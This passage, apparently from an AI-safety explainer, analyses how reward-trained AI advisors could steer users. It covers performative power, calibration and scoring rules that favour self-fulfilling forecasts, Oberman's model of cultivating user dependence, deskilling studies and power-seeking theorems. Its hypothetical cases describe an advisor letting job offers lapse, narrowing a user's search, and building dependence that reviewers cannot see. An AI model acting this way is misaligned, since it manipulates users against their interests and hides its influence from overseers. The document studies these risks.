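For an advisor with a lot of influence, the bound rules nothing out. Once P reaches 0.25, it allows a difference of 1, the largest possible between two match rates. The job advisor could easily bring P close to 0.25. At a reliance of 0.2, it could change the jobs of 20% of users just by recommending to each user a job she wouldn't have chosen. If it could also make her favourite offer lapse, it could change everyone's job. Hardt and colleagues show in a simple market model that a firm has the most performative power when it can tailor its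 decisions to each person, as a personal advisor does.

However, an advisor with high performative power can't necessarily make its advice come true more often by steering users. Its only influence might be to make users suspicious of whatever it recommends, which could change many decisions without making any more of them match its advice.

It is also easier to show that performative power is large than that it is small. Any experiment on a single action gives a lower bound on P, because the most powerful action must have at least that much effect. For example, Hardt and colleagues take a lower bound from a study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from second to first place gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. But a developer who wants to use the 4LP bound as evidence of safety needs an upper limit on P, which has to cover every policy that training might produce. The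 limit would also apply only to one moment, and only to the average user, so a system that completely controls 1% of its users and leaves the rest alone would have a P of 0.01.

### Calibrated forecasts can hide steering

If performative power is hard to measure, a developer could instead check whether the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and similarly for other probabilities. However, a forecaster could do well on this test by changing the world rather than describing it.

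Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always be calibrated, to any desired precision, however its forecasts affect the outcomes. The proof assumes that outcomes lie in a limited range and that forecasts don't alter the facts about a person on which they are based. The forecaster may also have to choose between forecasts at random. One method that Perdomo uses, an older algorithm called K29, works like this:

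1. A new user arrives. For each forecast the algorithm could give, it looks back at similar users who got similar forecasts and adds up how far the outcomes were above or below what it had said.
2. If the outcomes were too high on balance even for a forecast of 100%, it forecasts 100%. If they were too low even for 0%, it forecasts 0%.
3. Otherwise it gives the forecast for which the past errors cancel out.

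The algorithm stops errors from piling up in one direction. It works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works with a user who reacts to what she hears. To get a finished predictor, Perdomo saves the rule from each round and picks one at random for every new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases.

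But a calibrated forecast may be useless. In Perdomo's example, any forecast up to 50% makes an event one percentage point more likely than forecast, and any higher forecast makes it one point less likely than forecast, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a tiny amount more is right on average, and is calibrated by any test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike. The forecaster's average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% for every coin flip. The forecasts explain none of the variance, so they don't help distinguish cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

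A forecaster who always said 0% would do much better. The event would then happen only 1% of the time, so the average squared error would be 0.01. Always saying 100% would do equally well, because the event would happen 99% of the time. Either forecast reduces the error by making the outcome nearly certain.

Perdomo takes this to show that calibration is too weak a goal and that a good predictor should make use of its influence. That is reasonable if the people running the predictor want the outcomes it produces, but it gives a user who is trying to make up her own mind reason to worry. Perdomo adds that someone who looked only at a calibrated predictor's results might conclude that it wasn't affecting them. If the job advisor gives 100 users a 95% chance of taking the hospital job and 95 of them take it, its record is equally good whether they preferred the hospital all along or their other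 offers lapsed.

### Why accuracy rewards favour predictable outcomes

Chan showed that proper scoring rules can reward exaggeration when the forecast affects the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on these rules assumes that the forecast has no such effect, as McCarthy did explicitly in 1956. A second problem affects even a forecaster who never exaggerates, because when several forecasts would be honest, the score favours some over others.

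Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the quadratic score. If the forecaster gives probability p_i to the outcome that occurs, the score is

2p_i − (the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities).

For a self-fulfilling forecast, the true probabilities equal the forecast ones, and the expected score simplifies to the sum of their squares.

Suppose the user is choosing between the hospital and the start-up, and the advisor tells her how likely she is to choose the hospital. If it says 80% or more, she treats the matter as settled, stops looking into the start-up, and takes the hospital job 95% of the time. If it gives a lower figure, she keeps comparing the two jobs and takes the hospital job 50% of the time. Exactly two forecasts are therefore self-fulfilling, 50% and 95%.

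- **Forecast of 0.5.** The squares add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Whichever job she takes, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- **Forecast of 0.95.** The squares add up to 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. The score is 1.9 − 0.905 = 0.995 if she takes the hospital job and 0.1 − 0.905 = −0.805 if she takes the start-up job. The average is 0.95 × 0.995 − 0.05 × 0.805 = 0.905.

The advisor gets its highest score by forecasting 0.95. This forecast is accurate, and it makes the user stop considering the start-up. A forecast of 0.5 would have been just as honest, and 45 fewer of every hundred such users would have taken the hospital job.

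The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, ranks the two forecasts the same way. With this rule, the expected score of a self-fulfilling forecast is minus its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The forecast of 0.95 scores about −0.20 and the forecast of 0.5 about −0.69. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this score is the negative of the loss used to train large language models. When a model learns to predict text that already exists, its predictions can't change the text, so the preference for more certain forecasts has no effect. The preference matters when people see the predictions and react to them.

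Some proper scoring rules do not always give a higher expected score to the forecast with lower entropy. With two outcomes, the expected score for honesty is a convex function of the probability (its graph curves upwards), so it is highest at one end of the range but may be low at the other. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to make binary forecasts almost accurate. These rules favour whichever self-fulfilling forecast gives the highest chance to one particular outcome, so the forecaster still has a reason to influence events. They are also impractical, because a small misreport can lower the expected score enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly strong guarantee has this drawback.

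In another example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic score gives them 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82, so it scores a probable collapse (90%) the same as a probable escape (10%) and scores the uncertain 60% forecast lowest.

The problem remains even if there is only one self-fulfilling forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an event whose only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%, but whose true chance falls by almost as much as the forecast is lowered. In their example, a forecast of 0% would reduce the true chance to 2.4%. Its expected quadratic score would be 0.952, higher than the 0.68 for the honest forecast of 80%. The forecaster can therefore make a likely event rare while being wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, an error too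 small for most accuracy checks to detect.

These cases were built to illustrate the problem, but it also appears in randomly generated ones. In 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, where the true probabilities were a random linear function of the forecast, the highest-scoring forecast was at an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-fulfilling forecast. The simulations are simple, and real users may respond to forecasts quite differently.

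Repeatedly fitting the advisor to past data doesn't give it the same preference. Each round of training takes the users' latest behaviour as given and matches the forecast to it. In the example with the two jobs, if the advisor starts with a forecast of 50%, half its users take the hospital job and the forecast stays at 50%. If it starts at 85%, 95% of users take the job, and the forecast moves up to 95% and stays there. The final forecast depends on the starting one, not on which forecast scores better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a forecast that retraining leaves unchanged *performatively stable* and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected while it is in use never contradict it. The advisor can still end up narrowing the user's search, but only by accident.

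### True predictions that are still at fault

Some philosophers argue that a prediction can be faulty even if it comes true. They object to the way a self-fulfilling prediction comes true, even when the result is harmless. Someone believes the prediction and acts on it, which brings about the predicted outcome. Often the people involved have treated something as fixed when their own actions were influencing it.

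In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published a famous and much-disputed experiment that illustrates this. They told teachers that certain pupils were about to "bloom" intellectually, though they had picked the names at random. Eight months later, these pupils had gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. If the teachers' expectations caused the difference, the teachers had mistaken an effect of their own teaching for a fact about the children.

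Events eventually expose an ordinary mistaken forecast, but they appear to confirm a self-fulfilling one, so nobody looks for the mistake. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because the forecaster can say it only made a prediction and the person who acted can say they only relied on one. If someone asks the user why she never looked into the start-up, she might answer that the advisor was almost sure she would choose the hospital, and the developer could point out that the advisor's forecasts are well calibrated. Both answers would be true, but neither gives a reason to think the hospital was the better job.

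Many predictions that change the world are welcome. Perdomo calls this influence "a feature, not a bug", since the purpose of predicting illness, for example, is to cure it. People hope to prove a prediction of illness wrong, but self-fulfilling predictions can be welcome too. Rosenthal and Jacobson's favoured pupils learned more, and a patient who hears that she will probably walk again may keep up her exercises because of it.

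The reply shows that influence isn't a fault in itself, but it doesn't answer the worry about hidden mistakes. Being open about the influence helps only partly. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome, everyone involved may understand that the prediction will lead to the patient's death, but nobody will ever find out if it was wrong. The job advisor's user is in a better position, provided the advisor tells her what it is doing. If it says that it recommends the hospital and would like to help her get the job, she can question the plan or turn it down. But if it says only that she will probably choose the hospital, she may take this as information about herself.

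*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that research on the ethics of algorithms has neglected such questions in favour of bias and discrimination, and that such predictions place new responsibilities on developers and regulators. A reward for accuracy can't settle these questions, because it doesn't depend on whether the user welcomes the influence. It can even penalize the most useful predictions. Suppose the advisor warns the user that there is an 80% chance she will miss the start-up's deadline, and she sets an alarm and meets it. The quadratic score for that warning is 2 × 0.2 − 0.68 = −0.28. If she had ignored the warning, and the 80% figure was right, the expected score would have been 0.68.

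## When building dependence is a profitable investment

In the job-offer example, raising the user's reliance from 0.2 to 0.8 lifted the match rate from 0.60 to 0.90. That comparison left out how the advisor would increase her reliance. Few people hand over most of their decisions after one conversation, and a message meant to win her confidence may do less for the decision at hand. The advisor gives up a little reward now for more reward on many later recommendations, and Oberman works out when this trade is worthwhile.

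### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman's paper responds to the old idea in AI safety that a system which can only talk is safe because people are free to ignore it. He replies that people have this freedom in a single exchange, but a relationship with an advisor can last for years. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

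In the model, the advisor's own messages change the user's reliance from one round to the next:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and zero for a plain answer. The *fading rate* δ is the share of her reliance that wears off each round. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow. With η = 0.01 and no fading, a message raises her reliance from 0 to 0.01, but only from 0.50 to 0.505.

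If the advisor sends such messages in every round, reliance approaches η/(η + δ). Without fading, the limit is 1, so the user ends up following all the advice. If reliance fades as fast as the messages build it, it levels off at 0.5.

### The choice between answering and cultivating

In each round, the advisor chooses between two kinds of message. *Answering* gives the most helpful reply and builds no reliance. *Cultivating* builds reliance at rate η but lowers the immediate reward by c. Each unit of reliance then adds α to the advisor's reward in every round. In Oberman's model, the reward is approval, and he assumes that people who already defer to the advisor rate the same answer more highly.

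One cultivating message raises reliance by η(1 − ε), which adds αη(1 − ε) to the next round's reward. The increase then shrinks as reliance fades, and the advisor discounts later rounds by γ. Added up over all later rounds, the message is worth

γαη(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

Cultivating pays if this is more than c. It is worth most when ε is 0, because reliance then has the most room to grow. Setting ε to 0 and solving for γ gives the *patience threshold*:

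γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Oberman proves that an advisor with a discount factor at or below γ* does best by always answering. If γ is above γ* and reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ),

and to answer from then on. Past this level, so little room is left that another cultivating message wouldn't earn back its cost.

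With α = 1 and both c and η at 0.1, the threshold discount factor is 0.5. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.45 never cultivates reliance, while one at 0.55 cultivates it twice and leaves it at 0.19. The level of reliance at which the advisor stops then rises quickly, to one third at a discount factor of 0.6, eight ninths at 0.9 and about 0.99 at 0.99. A patient advisor does eventually stop, but by then the user follows nearly everything it recommends.

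The advisor cultivates early because any reliance it builds raises its reward in every later round. Suppose it plans to answer now and cultivate next time. Swapping the two makes the sacrifice slightly larger after discounting, because it comes one round sooner, but adds a round of higher reward. Below the stopping level, the added reward outweighs the larger sacrifice. Oberman compares this to firms that charge low prices to win customers who will find it hard to switch, then raise prices later. He also contrasts it with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's well-known economic model of addiction, in which the addict does the planning and people who care little about the future are more prone to addiction. In Oberman's model, dependence comes from the patience of the advisor, which does the planning.

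The pattern changes if reliance fades, because the advisor then has to maintain it. Oberman has no exact formula for this case, but he computed the best policy for four sets of parameter values. Depending on the values, the advisor either cultivates reliance forever or alternates between cultivating and answering to keep reliance near one level.

The threshold γ* also depends on the cost of cultivation, c. If c is 0, γ* is 0, and any advisor that gives the future any weight will cultivate dependence. Cultivation may have no cost when the advisor is rewarded for approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust and their stated likelihood of returning, and that people also rated these replies as better. An advisor that gave such replies would gain approval immediately and reliance later.

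### Dependence under a matching reward

Oberman doesn't analyse a matching reward, so the rest of this derivation goes beyond his paper. The match rate from the job-offer example can be rearranged:

εs + (1 − ε)p = p + (s − p)ε.

This reward has the same form as Oberman's, with a fixed part p and an extra s − p for each unit of reliance. His theorem therefore applies with α = s − p, provided s and p stay the same from round to round. Here α follows from how the developer calculates the reward, whereas in the approval version it rests on an assumption about how reliant users rate answers.

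Building dependence raises the advisor's score only if s, the probability that the user reaches the recommended outcome by following the advice, is greater than p, the probability that she reaches it on her own. Suppose the advisor recommends the hospital job and tells her to bargain hard over pay, but hospitals withdraw the offer from 60% of people who do. Then s is 0.4. If p is 0.5, the advisor scores better when she ignores its advice.

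Now suppose the advisor makes a long series of recommendations, such as which insurance to buy or which invitation to accept, and gets a reward each time the outcome matches its recommendation. The user always reaches the recommended outcome when she follows the advice (s = 1) and reaches it half the time otherwise (p = 0.5), so α is 0.5. The advisor can use a message to reassure her that she can leave such decisions to it, instead of helping her carry out the current recommendation. This builds reliance at a rate of η = 0.01 but lowers the current chance of a match by 2 percentage points (c = 0.02). Reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade.

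The patience threshold is 0.02 / (0.005 + 0.02) = 0.80. The first such message raises the match rate by 0.005 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.80, the later rounds together count as much as four undiscounted rounds, so the message gains 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, which equals the loss from sending it. At 0.95, they count as much as 19 undiscounted rounds, and the gain is 0.095.

At γ = 0.95, the advisor keeps cultivating until reliance reaches about 0.79, which takes 156 rounds. Her match rate is then about 0.90, up from 0.50. The advisor doesn't need to plan 156 rounds ahead. Rewards that distant have almost no weight at this discount factor, but the gains from each message offset its initial loss much sooner, and the small increases in reliance add up.

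If 1% of her reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise only slightly, to 0.81. But reliance would level off at 0.5, and the advisor would have to keep cultivating to hold it there. The advisor would still benefit, because its match rate minus the cost of cultivating would settle at 0.73, compared with 0.50 if it never cultivated.

The value of dependence varies with how predictable the user is. The other numbers in this table stay the same.

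| Own-choice probability (p) | Extra reward per unit of reliance (α) | Patience threshold (γ*) | Reliance when cultivation stops, at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.952 | Cultivation never starts |

An advisor gains little by making a predictable person dependent, because it can recommend what she was already going to do. It gains most from people whose choices are hard to guess, such as someone who has just moved to a new country or can't make up her mind. They may also need impartial advice the most.

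Better forecasting therefore weakens the incentive to build dependence. If the advisor asks good questions and raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, each unit of reliance is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5. Removing the user's other options also weakens this incentive. Once the rival job offers have lapsed, p is 1 and the advisor gains nothing from her reliance. If a developer stops the advisor from interfering with her options, the advisor could therefore have more reason to cultivate her reliance instead.

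Cultivation would also be hard to spot in the recommendations. Oberman points out that a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway. An advisor with a matching reward has reason to do this, because recommending the user's favourite option also gives the best chance of a match. A reviewer who checked only whether the advice changed the user's decisions would find nothing wrong during these rounds.

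As with the missing deadline reminders, training may not find this policy, because the first message adds only half a percentage point to the match rate in each later round.

### Users who learn, resist or ask someone else

Oberman calls his equation for reliance a caricature. It gives each user one number for all topics, although someone might trust an advisor on insurance and ignore it on careers. It also makes reliance depend only on how strongly the messages cultivate it, not on the quality of the advice. Oberman left out quality because he wanted a worst case that holds however good or bad the advice is.

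Evidence on how people revise their views of an AI system doesn't fit this steady growth well. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did grammar, travel-planning and image-question tasks with an AI assistant. In each of 7,200 trials, participants decided whether to use the AI, found out whether it was correct, and reported how accurate they expected it to be. The reported belief didn't change in 67.3% of trials, and was more likely to change when the result surprised the participant. When it did change, it usually moved in the direction of the feedback, and by roughly as much as a standard statistical rule would recommend.

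Biswas and colleagues caution that a participant who gives the same number twice may still have changed her mind a little. A belief about an advisor's accuracy also isn't the same as reliance on it. But the results suggest that users respond to an advisor's record, often in jumps, as well as to its tone. People's trust in robots follows a similar pattern. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a construction robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, fell to 57.0 after a failure, and recovered to 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised. The apology didn't improve the robot's deliveries, so if it caused the recovery, it was a cultivating message in Oberman's sense.

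Whether this responsiveness protects the user depends on what she counts as a success. If a string of unhappy outcomes makes her stop listening, a patient advisor has a lot to lose from bad advice, and the matching reward becomes indirectly tied to her welfare. If she instead judges the advisor by how often its recommendations come true, steering her improves the record she uses to decide how much to trust it, and each success makes the next one easier.

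The model also assumes that a user who doesn't follow the advice acts as if she had never heard it. Some people might instead do the opposite of what was recommended. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier robotics research that compared users who ignore a robot they distrust with users who deliberately go against it. A robot rewarded when the user takes a particular action could exploit the second kind of user by recommending the reverse. This doesn't work for an advisor with a matching reward, because it scores only if the user does what it recommended. With two options, p is 0 for a user who does the opposite whenever she isn't following the advice. In the example, α would rise to 1 and the patience threshold would fall to 0.67, so winning her over would be worth more than winning over someone who merely ignored the advice.

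The threshold formula also treats p and η as fixed, but both can change if the user draws conclusions from what the advisor says. For example, if she trusts the advisor less because it keeps praising itself, η becomes negative.

Suppose she also consults a second AI advisor, and follows it half the time when she doesn't follow the first. If the second also recommends the hospital, p rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the first advisor's patience threshold rises to 0.89. If the second recommends the start-up, p falls to 0.25 and the threshold falls to 0.73. A rival that disagrees therefore gives the first advisor more reason to build dependence. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reaches a similarly mixed result in a different model, in which an adviser can invest in appearing more credible. Wider use of personal AIs makes the adviser willing to invest more if the extra credibility matters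 only when the decision maker consults one, and less if it matters only when she doesn't.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about competition in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their model, a user talks to several AI systems with different goals and works out what to believe from their messages. Suppose a doctor consults systems sponsored by different drug companies, each of which wants to help patients but also favours its sponsor's drug. The biases cancel out when averaged, leaving the doctor's own goal. They prove that competition can serve the user about as well as one perfectly aligned system whenever some weighted combination of the systems' goals comes close to hers. This also holds if she evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one.

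Advisors with matching rewards probably don't meet this condition. The drug companies' systems all give some weight to patients' welfare, so combining them helps. But nothing makes a matching reward depend on the user's welfare, and adding more advisors with the same kind of reward doesn't change that. Choosing the best system also requires the user to compare them before she relies on any of them. Collina and colleagues don't model a user whose reliance on one system grows as she uses it, and such a user may never compare it with others.

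### Cultivated dependence, earned trust and lost skill

A user might follow 80% of an advisor's recommendations because the advice is excellent or because she has forgotten how to manage without it, so her compliance alone doesn't show that the advisor cultivated her dependence. Oberman's driver stopped checking the directions because they were usually right, and then lost the ability to find the way. Both could happen even if the assistant gained nothing from the driver's dependence.

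| Source of reliance | What builds it | If the advice gets worse | If she loses access to the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated dependence | Messages that encourage reliance without better advice | She may keep following it | She can still decide as well as before |
| Earned trust | A record of good advice | She relies on it less once she notices | She can still decide as well as before |
| Lost skill | Too little practice | She may not notice, or may have no good alternative | She decides worse than before |

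These sources can combine, but each requires different evidence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, from reliance, which is acting on their advice. It notes that people may accept an AI system's advice despite reservations about it. The ε in Oberman's model represents reliance, so it can be high even when trust is low.

Researchers usually judge reliance by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance as requiring the user to tell correct advice from incorrect. This works for a medical scan, but there may be no correct answer to which job someone should take. A matching reward makes the problem worse, because the developer then counts any recommendation that comes true as correct.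 *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which studies AI companions, proposes counting reliance as excessive when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other sources of support, or reduces the person's autonomy. This test doesn't need a correct answer, so if a user couldn't accept a dinner invitation without asking her advisor, her reliance would be a cause for concern even if she always enjoyed the dinners.

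A system's reward affects whether it has reason to limit reliance. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) tested a robot that cleared a table with a person and planned its actions around how much that person trusted it. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, but it sometimes adjusted trust by failing on purpose, because its goal was the team's long-term performance and maximising trust didn't always achieve that. An advisor with a matching reward has no such reason to limit reliance, since its match rate keeps rising with reliance as long as s is greater than p.

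A user's skill can decline even if the AI system has no incentive to encourage reliance. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who hands some tasks to an AI system and does the rest herself. She delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and her skill improves with practice and decays when she delegates. In the model's two stable end states, she is either fully skilled and delegates nothing, or has lost her skill and delegates everything. With the paper's standard settings, a person who starts exactly as skilled as the AI becomes fully skilled if she initially delegates slightly less than a third of her tasks, but loses her skill if she delegates slightly more. A more capable AI makes losing the skill more likely, because she needs longer to outperform it. Huang and Vishnoi didn't fit the model to data on real people, so the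 one-third figure is only an illustration.

The best experimental evidence comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants practised fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then attempted three more without help. Those who had used the AI got 57% of the final problems right, compared with 74% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI may have helped some weaker participants pass that cut-off. A second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

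How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, those who said they mainly asked for answers scored 65% on the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification scored 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people rather than how they used it. The trials also lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether the effect persists or grows.

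Evidence from medicine on whether using AI erodes skill is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used such a tool. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% after the tool was removed, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The two studies counted different things, and the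 Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest decline, but it shows that losing skill isn't inevitable.

With a matching reward, the advisor could still gain from the user's loss of skill. Suppose the user asks for help comparing the three employment contracts. The advisor could explain which clauses matter and let her compare them, or tell her which contract is best. If doing the comparison herself would make her less reliant next time, an advisor with a long enough horizon gets more reward by giving her the answer.

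## What the power-seeking theorems say about such an advisor

Letting a rival offer lapse and encouraging a user to depend on the advisor both look like ways of seeking power. Some AI safety researchers, following Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, expect capable AI agents to seek power whatever their goals, because survival, resources and freedom to act help with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it. The paper's theorems cover little of the job advisor's case, so they don't show that its incentive to control the user follows from a general law about agents. For some of the actions that benefit the advisor most, the theorems count against such an incentive.

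### POWER

The theorems concern a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on the state it is in. For a reward function R, the *optimal value* V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get starting from state s. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, so they average this value over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

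POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_(R from D)[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, and the right path leads to a junction where the agent can choose any of three other end states. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there permanently. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the horizon is long enough that only the end state matters.

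The highest of the four rewards is equally likely to be in any of the four places, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. On the left the agent can take only one reward, which averages 1/2, while on the right it can take the best of three, which averages 3/4. These averages are also the POWER of the left end state and of the junction. For example, the optimal value at the left end state is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R, which averages 1/2.

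The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and the highest is on the left in 6 of these and on the right in 18. When Turner and colleagues write that an action is optimal for "most" reward functions, they are counting rearrangements like these. They don't claim that a developer is equally likely to choose each one.

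### What the theorem requires

In general, the result requires that the agent have more ways to spend its future on one side than on the other. Specifically, Turner and colleagues require that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every possible future on the left into a possible future on the right. If the agent also can't reach either side by any other action, then going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as going left, whatever the discount factor.

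A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. It compares only the states and cycles in which the agent can settle, so it applies to more environments. A running agent can usually settle in many states or cycles, but shutdown leaves it only one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. Chance events can break the symmetry they rely on if those events affect the two sides differently. Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

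An action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to every long-run outcome available from the other state, and to others as well, but for most rewards going there is a detour.

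### A reward the developer already knows

Counting reward functions makes sense when nobody knows what the agent's reward will be, but the developer of the job advisor chose the matching reward and so knows what it is.

The advisor's reward depends on which job it recommends and which job the user ends up in. With three jobs there are nine combinations, and the advisor gets 1 for the three that match and 0 for the other six. The rearrangements in the theorem include all 84 ways of choosing three combinations to reward. One of them rewards the advisor for recommending the bank when the user ends up at the hospital. Even if most of the 84 favoured some action, the matching reward might be an exception.

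The developer can instead work out the incentive directly. The causal diagram shows that the advisor has an instrumental control incentive on the user's options, information and reliance, and the match-rate formula shows how much each is worth to the advisor. This argument covers only one kind of reward, but it doesn't assume a symmetry or a probability distribution over goals.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The matching reward illustrates their concern, since a developer might choose it to avoid rewarding flattery. But only the direct calculation shows that this reward encourages harmful power-seeking.

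### The advisor's options and the user's options

POWER measures what the agent can achieve, so an advisor's POWER can fall while its control over the user grows. To see this, suppose we attach random rewards, uniform as before, to the three jobs. After each action in the table below, the advisor can influence the user only through its recommendation. With probability ε she follows it and takes whichever job has the highest reward. Otherwise she makes her own choice, which has an average reward of 1/2. With all three offers open, the advisor's POWER over her job is

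ε × 3/4 + (1 − ε) × 1/2.

If only two offers remain, 2/3 replaces 3/4, because that is the average of the better of two random rewards.

| What the advisor does | Match rate | Advisor's POWER over her job |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the hospital | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Asks questions first | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lets the start-up's offer lapse | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gets her to rely on it more | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Removes both rival offers | 1.00 | 0.50 |

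Building reliance raises both the match rate and POWER, because a user who follows most recommendations can be sent to any of the three jobs. The theorems therefore fit reasonably well for the patient advisor that cultivates dependence. They don't fit the advisor that removes job offers, which has the highest match rate in the table but the lowest POWER, because the hospital job is the only outcome it can still bring about.

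The theorems also don't establish that an agent with more POWER leaves other people with less. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long horizons would gather resources at others' expense, but write that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example in which one person's power doesn't reduce anyone else's. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so deferential that any of them could change the toppings just by suggesting it, so they all have complete power over the order at the same time. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

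A user who relies heavily on the advisor is like one of these friends. The advisor can gain power over her choice of job without taking away her ability to overrule it. An advisor that declines her other job offers does reduce her options, but POWER can't show this because it measures only the advisor's options.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

No real advisor follows an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say a person has the power to win, since they have no way of finding that policy. Similarly, an advisor that has never learned what happens when it omits a deadline reminder can't deliberately use such omissions to control anyone.

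In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They ask instead whether a decision-making procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: a ghost kills the player, or the player reaches a cherry or an apple. If the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four. Swapping death's utility with that of either fruit turns each order that favours death into one that favours survival, so each has two such counterparts.

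Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version. Suppose every setting that leads to outcome set A has n counterparts that lead to set B, and no two settings share a counterpart. Then at least n times as many rearranged settings lead to B as to A. The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. Even picking an ending at random counts as retargetable here, because B contains more endings and so is always the more likely result. A procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not retargetable towards any other outcome.

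For the job advisor, the procedure is the training process, and the reward is one of its settings. The theorem applies only if changing the reward would change what the trained advisor does, which isn't guaranteed. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, for example, accidentally reversing a penalty didn't make the model mention nationality.

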